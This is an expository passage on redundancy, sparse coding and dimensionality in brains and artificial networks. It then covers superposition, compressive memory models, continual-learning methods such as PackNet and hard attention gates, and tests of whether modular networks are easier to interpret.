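Here C is the most information a set of signals could carry, and H is the amount they actually carry. Two neurons that are each either on or off can carry at most 2 bits. If they always turn on and off together, and are on half the time, they carry only 1 bit and their redundancy is 50 per cent. Barlow's reassessment, *Redundancy reduction revisited*, explains that the original definitions were for discrete signals such as letters, while neuroscientists often treat nerve signals as continuous and noisy. Some repetition is useful when signals are noisy, and Barlow came to think his original hypothesis had overemphasised economical coding.

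Sparse coding is a more specific proposal, that the brain represents each image with a few active neurons from a large population. Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested it in 1996 by building small patches of natural images from a set of basic patterns. Their method minimised a quantity of the form

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where x is the patch, φᵢ is one of the patterns and aᵢ is how strongly it is used. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many patterns at once. The method learned patterns resembling short edges at particular angles and places, much like the features that neurons respond to in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

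Later comparisons with V1 gave mixed results. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* reports that early models produced edge detectors that were too uniform, but that limiting the number of active neurons, rather than their average activity, gave a more realistic variety. Natural viewing conditions also made V1 activity sparser. However, several recent studies of mice and monkeys found V1 activity that was neither sparse nor low-dimensional.

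A code can be sparse without being low-dimensional. Here are two ways to give each of 128 images its own pattern of activity:

| Code | Neurons | Average number active | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each image | 128 | 1 | 127 |
| A different on–off pattern for each image | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |

The first code uses less activity, while the second uses fewer neurons and dimensions. If one neuron dies, the first code loses one image, whereas the second can no longer distinguish each of the 128 images from one other image. Whether a brain or network is "compact" therefore depends on whether one measures its activity or its number of neurons and dimensions.

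### Counting dimensions

Researchers often measure the dimensionality of activity with the participation ratio. The first section calculated it from each component's share of the variance, but the raw variances λ give the same answer:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If activity varies along three perpendicular directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the sum of the variances is 6 and the sum of their squares is 18. The participation ratio is 6²/18, or 2. The activity varies along all three directions, but it counts as two-dimensional by this measure because one direction accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

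Another measure, effective rank, depends on how evenly the variance is spread. Its usual form gives about 2.4 for the same three variances. A figure for a brain can therefore be compared with a figure for a network only if both come from the same measure.

Many neuroscientists long thought that activity in large groups of neurons had few dimensions. The Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest* (2019) describes studies that had found strong correlations between neurons, which it calls somewhat surprising because less correlated neurons could transmit more information. According to *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, some researchers also proposed that visual processing reduces dimensionality stage by stage, until only a few dimensions remain to guide behaviour.

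### The spectrum of mouse visual cortex

In 2019, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues published evidence against simple low-dimensional accounts. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at large sets of images, including 2,800 natural ones (*On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, 2020), and then found the principal components of the activity. To do this, one subtracts the average response, calculates how strongly each pair of neurons varies together, and splits the resulting matrix into perpendicular directions (*Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, 2022).

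Noise adds variance unrelated to the images, so the researchers showed each image twice. They found the components from one set of responses and kept only the variance that the other set shared. Random noise differs between showings, so it tends to cancel out.

The variance of the nth component followed a power law:

λₙ ∝ 1/n^α

For natural images, the exponent α was close to 1, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth. The table shows how much the exponent matters, assuming the power law holds exactly over 1,000 dimensions.

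| Exponent α | Variance in the first ten components | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 510 |
| 1 | 39% | 34 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.5 |

When α is 1, the first ten components contain much of the variance, but the other 990 together contain more. The participation ratio of 34 barely reflects this long tail. Studying only the first few components would miss most of the variance, though that might not matter to a researcher who wanted only the strongest signals.

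The researchers also proved that variance cannot fall much more slowly than this if the code is to be smooth, meaning that small changes in an image cause only small changes in activity. Later components tend to represent finer details. If they had too much variance, a tiny change in the image could transform the whole pattern. For images that can vary in d independent ways, a smooth code needs

α > 1 + 2/d

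For natural images, d is large and the limit is close to 1. For images that vary in only a few ways, the limit is higher, and the exponents measured in mice were higher too. The 1/n pattern remained when the researchers altered the images to remove a similar pattern from them, so the pattern in the cortex didn't simply come from the images.

*The fractal brain* interprets the result as a compromise between an efficient code with no redundancy and a robust code with some redundancy. On this interpretation, a mouse's visual cortex uses nearly as many dimensions as it can without becoming too sensitive to small changes. This is plausible, but the recordings measured average responses to briefly flashed pictures, and activity that unfolds over time may have a different structure.

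### How many dimensions there really are

Newer analyses of mouse visual cortex differ on the long tail. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) used different methods to separate signals from noise. It reports a "broken" power law, in which the later components shrink faster than the earlier ones, and a substantially lower dimensionality than previous work suggested. Models also predicted the activity of the strongest components more than 25 per cent better than that of single neurons, which is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret a population without explaining each neuron.

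*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed Stringer and colleagues' data with a method that can detect curved surfaces. Activity can follow a curved line through many dimensions even though a single number gives its position on the line, and a standard analysis would then overestimate the dimensionality. The reanalysis found no sign of such an overestimate. It estimated about 150 dimensions for all 2,800 images, which agreed with the participation ratio, and about 15 for a random subset of 32 images.

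An exact 1/n pattern over 2,800 dimensions would have a participation ratio of only about 44, so the real spectrum probably isn't an exact power law, or noise inflates the estimate. The drop from 150 to 15 also shows that the estimate depends strongly on the number of images. With only 32 images, the measured activity can't have more than 31 dimensions. The exact dimensionality of mouse visual cortex is unsettled, but these results make it unlikely that a handful of dimensions is enough to describe its activity.

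Similar patterns appear in other species. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to 1 in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. The study of human visual cortex that described the low-dimensional account found a power law in brain scans across almost four orders of magnitude of dimensions. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) analysed human brain areas separately. Most areas along the pathway for recognising objects had an exponent near 1, but several higher areas did not fit a power law well.

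### The same measurement in networks

Researchers can calculate the same spectrum for a layer of a network. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) did this for "digital twins", which are networks trained to predict the responses of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. When the twins processed naturalistic videos, their hidden layers generally had higher exponents than those reported for mice, so the networks' activity was more concentrated in a few dimensions. The exponents also varied with how well the networks predicted the neurons' responses.

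The study also cites earlier work in which digital twins predicted individual neurons well but failed to reproduce the geometry of the whole population. This can happen because the dominant components may explain most of what each neuron does, while the long tail involves small signals spread across thousands of neurons. A digital twin that predicts single neurons well can therefore still mislead researchers about how the brain organises information.

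Training can change how closely a network's spectrum matches the brain's. The macaque study found that networks more robust to small input changes had spectra closer to those of macaque V1. This fits Stringer and colleagues' argument about smoothness, but the networks also changed in other ways, including the spatial detail they responded to most strongly, so the spectrum alone may not explain the difference.

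All these networks process images, and text and pictures vary in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show that language models use fewer dimensions than the brain's language areas. Testing that would require recordings from many individual neurons while people read the same varied text given to the model.

### More features than units

A layer can store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Its dimensionality is therefore also not a count of the features it represents.

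Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three features, for example "French", "legal text" and "a list". The activity of two units is a point on a plane, so the features can point in three directions 120° apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Legal text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A list | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read out a feature, a later layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction and adds up the results. If only French is present, the readout is 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting the negative values to zero gives exactly the right answer. If French and legal text are both present, each has a readout of only 0.5. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and every readout is 0.

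Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that small networks trained on rarely active features learned similar geometric arrangements. Larger layers can represent many more features, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular.

Both units in the example are polysemantic, since each responds to unrelated features. "French" is a poor label for Unit 1 because its activity also changes with legal text and lists. If each feature appears equally often and on its own, the participation ratio is 2, so even a perfect measurement of dimensionality would not reveal the third feature. Finding the features requires looking for directions instead of units, as methods such as sparse autoencoders do.

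Neurons with mixed selectivity also respond to several things, but they add dimensions to the population's activity, as in the picture-and-rule task, whereas superposition fits more features into the available dimensions. Recording a single unit can't distinguish the two, because they differ in how the whole population's activity is arranged.

Superposition also changes the effect of removing a unit. Removing Unit 2 makes "legal text" and "a list" indistinguishable, so a layer this small has no spare units. In a larger layer, where each feature involves hundreds of units, removing one would slightly blur many features without erasing any. A small effect may therefore mean that the unit contributes slightly to many features, rather than that it is redundant.

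### Memories stored as gist and surprises

A system can also save space by storing only what it cannot predict. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) models human memory on this principle. In the model, the hippocampus stores a short conceptual summary of an event and a few surprising details, and the neocortex later fills in the rest from general knowledge. The evidence for this code comes from a computer model, not from recordings of a hippocampus.

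The language model Mistral 7B represents the neocortex and, as in Jun and colleagues' system, a Hopfield network represents the hippocampus. To store a story, the model turns it into a "gist" vector, a list of numbers that takes up the space of one token in the language model's input. It then measures how unexpected each phrase is given the gist and stores the most unexpected ones. For a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium, it stored the detail that she took a nap on the way. When the model recalled the story, it added that her favourite part was the shark tank, a detail that was not in the original.

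Spens and Burgess compared recall of 500 short stories when different amounts of information were stored. Storing the full text gave the most accurate recall but took the most space, while storing only the gist took the least space but gave the least accurate recall. Storing the gist with one or three details fell between the two on both measures.

The simulation measured space in tokens, which makes the gist look smaller than it is. Each token of Mistral's text takes about 15 bits to specify, so a 50-token story takes roughly 750. The gist vector contains 4,096 numbers, or more than 65,000 bits at the usual 16 bits per number. The simulation therefore has not shown that the gist and details take less information to store than the text, although much of the vector's precision may be unnecessary and the brain doesn't store memories in computer bits.

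The model is more convincing as an account of how memories change. Spens and Burgess trained the language model on its own reconstructions, to imitate the transfer of memories from hippocampus to neocortex. Its reconstructions of the stories then became less concrete, specific and detailed. People's written accounts of events in their lives changed in the same direction when they retold them months later, although another language model scored the texts in both cases.

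Prior knowledge also distorted the model's memories in ways that resemble human mistakes. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, British students who recalled an unfamiliar Native American story altered it to fit their expectations. Spens and Burgess first trained copies of the model on different sets of articles, then trained them all on this story. A copy trained on health articles added a doctor who bandaged a wound, and one trained on sports articles added a football match. The copies were trained on the story's original text, so the distortions came from the language model's prior knowledge, not from the gist code.

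Spens and Burgess say their work mainly models psychological data, not neural data. Their language model forgot old stories faster than they would expect people to. A compressed memory is also only useful with the right decoder. If the neocortex changes, an old gist may no longer mean what it did when the hippocampus stored it. Someone interpreting such a memory would need to understand the system that decodes it.

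### Whether language models compress concepts more than people do

The word "bird" groups thousands of species under one label and ignores many of the differences between them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared how people and more than 40 language models make this trade-off between compression and detail. The human data came from classic experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat, and an orange a more typical fruit than a squash.

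The researchers took each model's embeddings of the items, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them, and sorted them into compact groups with an algorithm called k-means. These groups matched the human categories much better than chance, with a typical best score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

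The models did much worse at reproducing differences within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name and compared this with people's ratings of typicality. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and it was generally even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best. By this measure, a model can represent robins and penguins as birds without representing robins as more typical.

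To score the trade-off itself, the researchers added two costs:

score = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance from the centre of the group)

I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about the item's identity. For eight items, it is 3 bits if each item has its own group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 0 if they form one group. Larger groups reduce I(X;C) but usually increase the second term, because their members are less alike. A lower total means a more efficient grouping. β, which sets the balance between the two terms, was 1.

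Every model's groups scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these concepts are more useful for flexible reasoning. They also report no correlation between a model's score and its performance on a broad test of knowledge, but their two correlation measures, −0.20 and 0.51, are too inconsistent to settle the question.

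The main result may be partly built into the method. K-means is designed to make groups compact in a model's embedding space, and the second cost measures compactness in an embedding space, but people did not form categories such as "furniture" to be compact in that way. Even if a model represented every item exactly as people do, k-means could still find groups with a lower score than the human categories. The original psychologists also deliberately included poor examples, such as a sticking plaster as clothing, which makes the human categories look more spread out.

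The weak match on typicality doesn't depend on this scoring method, so it is better evidence of a difference between models and people. A fairer test of compression would also measure distances using people's similarity judgements. If the human categories scored better than the models' groups by those distances, people and models might both be efficient, each for their own way of representing the world.

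## Testing how the three properties affect one another

If brains combine continual learning, modularity and redundancy, the three properties may support one another. Modules could keep new learning separate from old, and removing spare weights could leave room for new tasks. To confirm this, an experimenter has to change one property and see what happens to another, because measuring each separately can't show whether they affect one another.

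### Evolving networks that forget less

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, evolved small networks that controlled a simulated animal. The animal lived for three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Each season had its own four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the animal met all four every day. Which foods were poisonous varied at random between lifetimes, so the animal couldn't inherit knowledge of which to avoid. An animal that forgot the summer foods over the winter repeated its mistakes the next summer. Eating everything or nothing scored 0.5, and perfect choices scored 1.

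Each network had 27 units in five layers and at most 150 connections. Some of the units could be modulatory, which means that they controlled how fast other connections learned, much as chemicals such as dopamine do in a brain. The weight from unit j to unit i changed by

Δw = η · m · a_i · a_j

Here a_i and a_j are the activities of the two units, η is the step size and m is the modulatory signal that reaches unit i. This is Hebbian learning, except that the weight cannot change when m is 0.

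In one version of the experiment, evolution selected networks for performance alone, while in the other it also favoured networks with fewer connections. The table gives medians over 100 runs of each version.

| Measure | Performance alone | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Score when each change of season erased all learning | 0.91 | 0.91 |

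The last row comes from a control in which every change of season erased the networks' memories. The advantage of the connection cost disappeared, so it probably came from better handling of old learning rather than from faster learning in general. Networks without a connection cost did better in this control than when they could remember, which suggests that old learning mostly hindered them.

It is less clear that modules were responsible. The connection cost raised Q only slightly but more than halved the number of connections, and scores correlated more closely with the number of connections than with Q. Ellefsen and colleagues accept that sparse connections alone could have reduced forgetting. The summer and winter foods also had separate input units, so some of the separation was built in. When the researchers removed the modulatory units, neither version learned much (scores of 0.72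 and 0.70), so modules seem to help only if something stops learning in them at the right time.

No network had one module for summer and another for winter, as Velez and Clune (2017) point out in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*. The clearest kind of module separated the reward and punishment signals from the food inputs, and it appeared in 31 per cent of the networks with a connection cost and 4 per cent of the others. The idea that separate modules protect separate skills was therefore still untested.

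They tested it on a similar task in which both seasons had the same foods and food inputs. Two points at opposite ends of the network released a simulated chemical, one in summer and the other in winter, and only connections near the active point could learn. These networks developed a separate group of connections for each season. They typically retained 92 per cent of the seasonal knowledge they had, compared with 30 per cent for networks with ordinary modulatory units.

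A connection cost made no difference to performance in this experiment. Velez and Clune suggest that the task was too easy for it to matter, but this can't be the whole explanation, because networks without the chemical forgot badly with or without a connection cost. Networks with the chemical succeeded because it restricted each season's learning to different connections. The researchers had positioned it by hand to do this, and in preliminary tests evolution struggled to find suitable positions.

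### Two isolated modules against one network

Other researchers have built the modules in from the start. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) used the plant task and the 305 training schedules from Holton and colleagues' experiment. They compared a single recurrent network of 50 units with a modular network that had two isolated modules of 25 units each, one for the plants in task A and one for the plants in task B, and a shared output layer.

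The researchers multiplied the starting weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2, so that small weights would produce rich learning and large weights lazy learning. This made about 3,050 networks in all. They measured dimensionality as the number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance in the hidden units.

With large starting weights, activity was high-dimensional in both designs, and the modules made little difference. Dimensionality fell sharply when the starting weights were small, and the single networks then tended to apply rule B to the old plants, while the modular networks kept using rule A. Korte and colleagues argue that two tasks can easily use different directions when many are available, but compete for them when there are few.

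This is a plausible account of the single networks. The modular networks' success, however, follows almost directly from their design. Units in an idle module are inactive, and a weight gets no gradient when its input unit is inactive. Training on task B therefore leaves nearly everything that task A uses unchanged. The benefit was weaker when the researchers sent every plant to both modules. Much of the protection came from the researchers having already sorted the inputs by task.

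Korte and colleagues acknowledge that dimensionality may not have made the difference, because the starting weights also affect how training proceeds. A better test would restrict dimensionality directly, for example with a narrow layer, without changing the starting weights. Capacity is a less likely explanation, because the pattern held with 6 to 50 units per module, and in the main comparison the single network had more weights (3,100 against 1,850, not counting the output layer).

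In the original plant experiment, Holton and colleagues' networks showed no interference when the rules were 180° apart, but Korte and colleagues' single networks did when their starting weights were small. The newer networks were recurrent and nonlinear, which might explain the difference.

Korte and colleagues also report that the modular networks arranged the tasks by similarity. With small starting weights, the subspaces for tasks A and B were closely aligned when the rules were the same, further apart when they differed by 30° and furthest apart when they differed by 180°. This is hard to reconcile with the design they describe. If task A activates only the units in one module and task B only those in the other, the two subspaces have no units in common and should be perpendicular whatever the rules are. They also describe the measure inconsistently, as the largest principal angle in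 the main text and the smallest in an appendix. These problems affect the claim about similarity but not the results on forgetting, which don't depend on the angles.

### Why complete separation prevents transfer

Suppose the winter location of every plant in task A is 120° clockwise from its summer location. Task B then introduces new plants. A learner can store the rule once and use it for both tasks, or store a separate rule for each task in isolated modules.

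| | Task B has the same 120° rule | Task B has a 150° rule |
|---|---|---|
| One shared module | The learner can use the rule at once | Learning 150° may overwrite 120° |
| Two sealed modules | The learner has to discover 120° again | The 120° rule is safe |

Sealed modules prevent interference and transfer between two tasks, A and B, because no weight affects both. As in the fly circuit, learning B doesn't improve or worsen performance on A when the two tasks' gradients are perpendicular, and in sealed modules they always are. B also can't build on what was learned from A, because that knowledge is in weights B doesn't use.

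*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, an earlier paper from the group that studied the modular plant networks, makes this point about complete separation. The behavior of those modular networks is consistent with it. Their transfer was low and varied little with how similar the rules were, so they apparently gained little even when the new rule was one they already knew.

Partial separation may be a better compromise. Korte and colleagues added connections between their modules and still found reduced interference with up to half of the possible connections in place. With all of them in place, the two tasks' representations became more entangled.

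*Dynamically Modular and Sparse General Continual Learning* (Varma, Arani and Zonooz, 2023) describes a network in which the active parts depend on the image. Small controllers switch off some of the channels (groups of units that detect the same pattern) in a layer. Training rewards the controllers for switching off enough channels when the network answers correctly, and penalises them when it is wrong. Similar images end up using overlapping sets of channels, so the network can reuse what it learned from one image on another. The method doesn't require marked boundaries between tasks. It also replays stored examples, so separation is not its only protection against forgetting.

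Overlap based on image similarity could still cause interference when similar images need different answers, as in Flesch and colleagues' tree experiment. A learner in that situation has to share the features that describe a tree across tasks but keep the rules for using them separate.

### Pruning one task to make room for the next

Sharing can also work in one direction only, so that a new task uses old weights without changing them. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, made room for this by pruning:

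1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Delete the smallest 50 or 75 per cent of the weights in each layer.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover lost accuracy, then freeze them.
4. Train the deleted weights on the second task, starting from zero. The network can use the frozen weights but cannot alter them.
5. Prune the second task's weights, retrain the survivors and freeze them too. Repeat for each new task.

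A mask records which weights belong to each task. When the network returns to the first task, the mask switches off the weights added later, so the network's answers are exactly what they were before.

Mallya and Lazebnik began with a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, then trained it on birds, cars and flowers. The table shows the error rates with 75 per cent pruning.

| Task | Separate network for each task | One network with pruning | New output layer only |
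|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kinds of object | 28.4 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 22.6 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| Cars | 14.0 | 15.8 | 56.4 |
| Flowers | 8.7 | 9.8 | 20.5 |

The single pruned network did nearly as well as four separate networks and took up 595 megabytes instead of 2,173. It did not forget the first task when it learned new ones, but the pruning that made room for them had already raised the first task's error by about 2.5 percentage points. Pruning only 50 per cent at the start raised that error by less than a point, but the error on cars rose to 18.1 per cent because the network had less room left for that task.

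The weights are less neatly divided between tasks than the masks might suggest. A weight first used for birds is also used for every task added afterwards, so its label gives only its first use. One unit can also have incoming weights assigned to different tasks. Removing whole filters, which are the units of an image network, would give clearer divisions, but Mallya and Lazebnik could not remove enough of them to fit several tasks without a significant loss of accuracy. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists later methods that prune whole neurons.

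Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, reserved whole units and let training choose which ones. For each task, every hidden unit has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. Training gradually pushes the gates towards fully closed or fully open. When a later task arrives, the method multiplies the gradient of the weight between units i and j by

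1 − min(A_i, A_j)

where A_i and A_j are the highest values that the two units' gates reached in any earlier task. If both gates were fully open, the result is 0 and the weight can't change. If one of them was always closed, the weight can change freely. This does no harm, because the earlier tasks never used that connection.

The method also penalises a task for using units that no earlier task has used:

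penalty = Σ aᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) / Σ (1 − Aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the gate of unit i in the current task. Suppose earlier tasks have fully reserved four of a network's ten units. A new task that uses those four and two fresh ones has a penalty of 2/6, while a task that uses all six fresh ones has a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore favours reusing old units, which leaves fresh ones for later tasks. On sequences of eight image datasets, Serrà and colleagues report 45 to 80 per cent less forgetting than with existing methods.

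Both methods now have many successors. *SPARS* (2026) describes two of them, SupSup and Soft-Winning SubNetworks, which explore ways for tasks to share weights. Its own method relaxes the division between frozen and free weights. It lets some important weights change but penalizes the changes, much as elastic weight consolidation does.

### When a network has no room left

A pruned network has room for new tasks only because it had redundant weights to begin with. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights available to it, the share still free after n tasks is

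0.75ⁿ

If each task keeps a quarter of the weights that are still free, 75 per cent of the weights are free after the first task, 32 per cent after the fourth and 6 per cent after the tenth. If each task keeps half, only 0.1 per cent are free after the tenth. Later tasks can draw on more frozen weights, but those weights may not suit them.

*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) measures how full a network is by the percentage of its original weights that at least one task uses. As this percentage approaches 100 per cent, a method that never changes old weights loses its ability to learn. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) calls this capacity saturation. Its method, SPARC, divides the network equally among the tasks, which requires knowing in advance how many there will be.

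Pruning therefore helps continual learning by freeing redundant weights for new tasks. A network that already uses nearly all its capacity has few redundant weights to free, which may be why Marek and colleagues' most heavily pretrained models couldn't learn Spanish without getting worse at English. Someone who wants a compact network may prefer a very different amount of pruning from someone who wants a network that can keep learning, or may at least use the freed weights differently.

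A network can also grow. Progressive networks add a column of units for each task and connect it to all the earlier columns, so ten tasks need 45 sets of connections between columns and twenty need 190. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of tasks, and describes a method that returns redundant new neurons to a fixed pool. A network can also forget on purpose if Serrà and colleagues' gates are left partly open, so that new tasks gradually overwrite the oldest ones.

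Free weights don't help unless the network has a task label or some other way to select which ones to use. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) argues that forgetting depends on whether information about the task reaches the network, not on the network's size. On five successive tasks of two handwritten digits each, elastic weight consolidation scored 18.9 per cent. A hypernetwork, which generates the weights of another network, scored 98.8 per cent with a comparable number of parameters. A network that could classify only the last two of the ten digits would score about 20 per cent, so the test showed almost no sign that elastic weight consolidation had preserved the earlier tasks.

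*In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids task labels by using two halves, loosely modelled on the brain's hemispheres. Both halves learn every task, but one favours old material and the other explores new material. They train each other during a simulated sleep phase, and the more confident half gives the answer. The system forgot less than half as much as the best replay method in the comparison. It scored 98.3 per cent on the same digit tasks, but only 29.3 per cent on small photographs in 100 categories. Because both halves learn everything, they are partly redundant. This design therefore uses duplication to reduce forgetting, whereas Mallya and Lazebnik remove duplication.

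### Whether living brains show the same pattern

All these experiments used artificial networks, so they don't show that modules reduce forgetting in a living brain. Ellefsen and colleagues present that only as a possibility. The review *Network architectures supporting learnability* describes an evolutionary theory in which modular structure allows brains to adapt, but this theory isn't a measurement of forgetting in animals.

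The mice that Holton and colleagues mention are more relevant, because those with more separate neural representations of two tasks showed less interference. But separate representations don't require separate modules, since the same neurons can represent two tasks in perpendicular directions, as the hidden units did in the plant networks. The mice may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they learned the first task.

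A stronger test would be to vary how many neurons two tasks share in an animal's brain, then teach the animal those tasks one after the other. Researchers would have to measure both how well the animal remembers the first task and how much having learned it helps with the second. An animal that remembered the first task perfectly but learned the second no faster than an animal that had never learned the first would have the same problem as a network with sealed modules.

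## Testing whether specialised parts make a network easier to interpret

Engineers can give each task its own weights, and ordinary training sometimes divides a network into specialised parts. The last step of the argument is that such divisions make a network easier to interpret. To test this, someone has to try to explain the network and then check whether the explanation works. Measuring how modular the network is, or how many weights it can lose without performing worse, isn't enough.

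### What would count as success

Räuker and colleagues argue that an interpretation is only a hypothesis until it produces correct predictions. Someone who claims that a unit detects dogs should be able to predict how the network will respond to untested pictures. Even then, a claim tested only on photographs may not hold for drawings.

Many tests use circuits, the small parts of a network that can perform a task by themselves. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), a circuit is faithful if the model behaves the same way on the task when researchers corrupt everything outside it. The reverse test is to remove the circuit and keep the rest, which should make the model fail at the task. If two circuits pass both tests, researchers have less to explain in the smaller one.

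*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds two requirements. A circuit should use mostly the same units on different examples of a task, and it should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. In the paper's experiments, circuits made of large components met the first requirement but not the second, because removing one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as the task it was found for. Circuits made of single neurons differed between unrelated tasks, but they also varied too much between examples of the same task to meet the first requirement.

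A search method should also fail to find a good circuit when none exists. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) therefore includes a control that scrambles parts of a trained model so that it can no longer do the task. If the search still finds a good circuit, the search has probably created it.

### What continual-learning research has measured

Räuker and colleagues suggested that task labels could help people interpret weights or units reserved for particular tasks, though continual learning researchers had not been aiming for interpretability. Several later studies connect the two fields, but they are mostly about explaining forgetting or tracking explanations over time, and don't test whether the labels help people interpret the network.

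Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain forgetting one feature at a time. They treat each feature as a direction of activity, φ, whose length is the feature's strength. The feature's share of the layer's capacity is

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a C of 1. If two features of length 1 are 60° apart, each has a C of 0.8. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its C falls to 0.5, which makes it harder for later layers to separate it from the other. A network can also forget a feature that keeps its full share of capacity, if the feature's direction changes and later layers still read the old direction.

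The researchers looked for these changes in an image network that learned five pairs of classes, one pair at a time. To see whether later layers were reading the wrong directions, they built a new output layer that followed the important features to their new positions. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped with the others, so fading was probably the main cause of the lost accuracy. They call these results preliminary. They reserved only the output layers for particular tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether reserving weights elsewhere in the network would have made it easier to interpret.

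Good memory is weak evidence that a network's features are easy to tell apart. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied how overlap between features relates to forgetting. They used small networks trained with replay on artificial data, where they knew every feature in advance. Features that appeared rarely overlapped more, but they did not always fade. The features most vulnerable to forgetting were both weak and heavily overlapping, while strong ones often survived despite the overlap.

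A network can also keep its accuracy while the reasons for its answers change. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks shifted from relying on useful features, such as the shape of a bird's beak, to relying on the leaves behind the bird. *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP* (2023) measured this drift with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. Replay generally prevented drift, but in recurrent networks the explanations drifted more with replay than with no protection. An explanation written after one task may therefore need checking again after the next, even if the test scores haven't changed.

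### A true label that explains little

Suppose a robot arm learns 20 tasks with PackNet, Mallya and Lazebnik's method of pruning a network after each task and freezing the remaining weights. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark, gives each task in a 20-task sequence 5 per cent of the network. If task B is closing a window, the weights reserved for it can accurately be called "the module for task B", because training on later tasks never changes them and deleting them would stop the robot from closing windows but leave task A, which it learned earlier, unaffected.

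The label therefore passes an ablation test, but it doesn't explain how the robot closes the window. The module might find the handle and steer the arm towards it. Or, if the window was always in the same place during training, it might repeat one fixed movement. Both versions would have the same label and the same training score. If someone moved the window 10 centimetres to the left, the first robot would probably still close it, and the second would miss. Knowing which weights belong to task B doesn't help predict which will happen.

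Finding out how the network does task B would still take a lot of work. If the network has a million weights, even the module has 50,000. Some of the computation may also happen outside the module, because task B can use the frozen weights of earlier tasks. And the robot might use one method for stiff windows and another for loose ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual way of finding circuits averages each connection's importance over a task's examples, so it can't show when different examples use different mechanisms.

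The label is more useful to someone who wants to remove a skill. If task B was the last task learned, deleting its weights returns the network to its earlier state, without anyone having to understand those weights. *A continual learning survey* (2019) reports zero forgetting for both PackNet and the gates used by Serrà and colleagues, so the labels should stay accurate as training continues. Removal is less clean if later tasks rely on task B's weights. The robot might also have learned much of the same skill elsewhere in the network from a related task, such as closing a drawer.

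### Modules from training and design

Räuker and colleagues report very limited success in dividing ordinary networks into many distinct modules after training. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* describes its trained image networks as rather monolithic in absolute terms, although they were easier to divide than shuffled ones.

Training a network to be modular gives clearer divisions. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* made small networks easier to divide with little loss of accuracy, but presented better interpretability only as a hope. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) penalised wiring length and swapped units to shorten the connections further, which produced networks with visible modules. A visible module is a good place to start interpreting a network, but a diagram alone doesn't show what the module computes.

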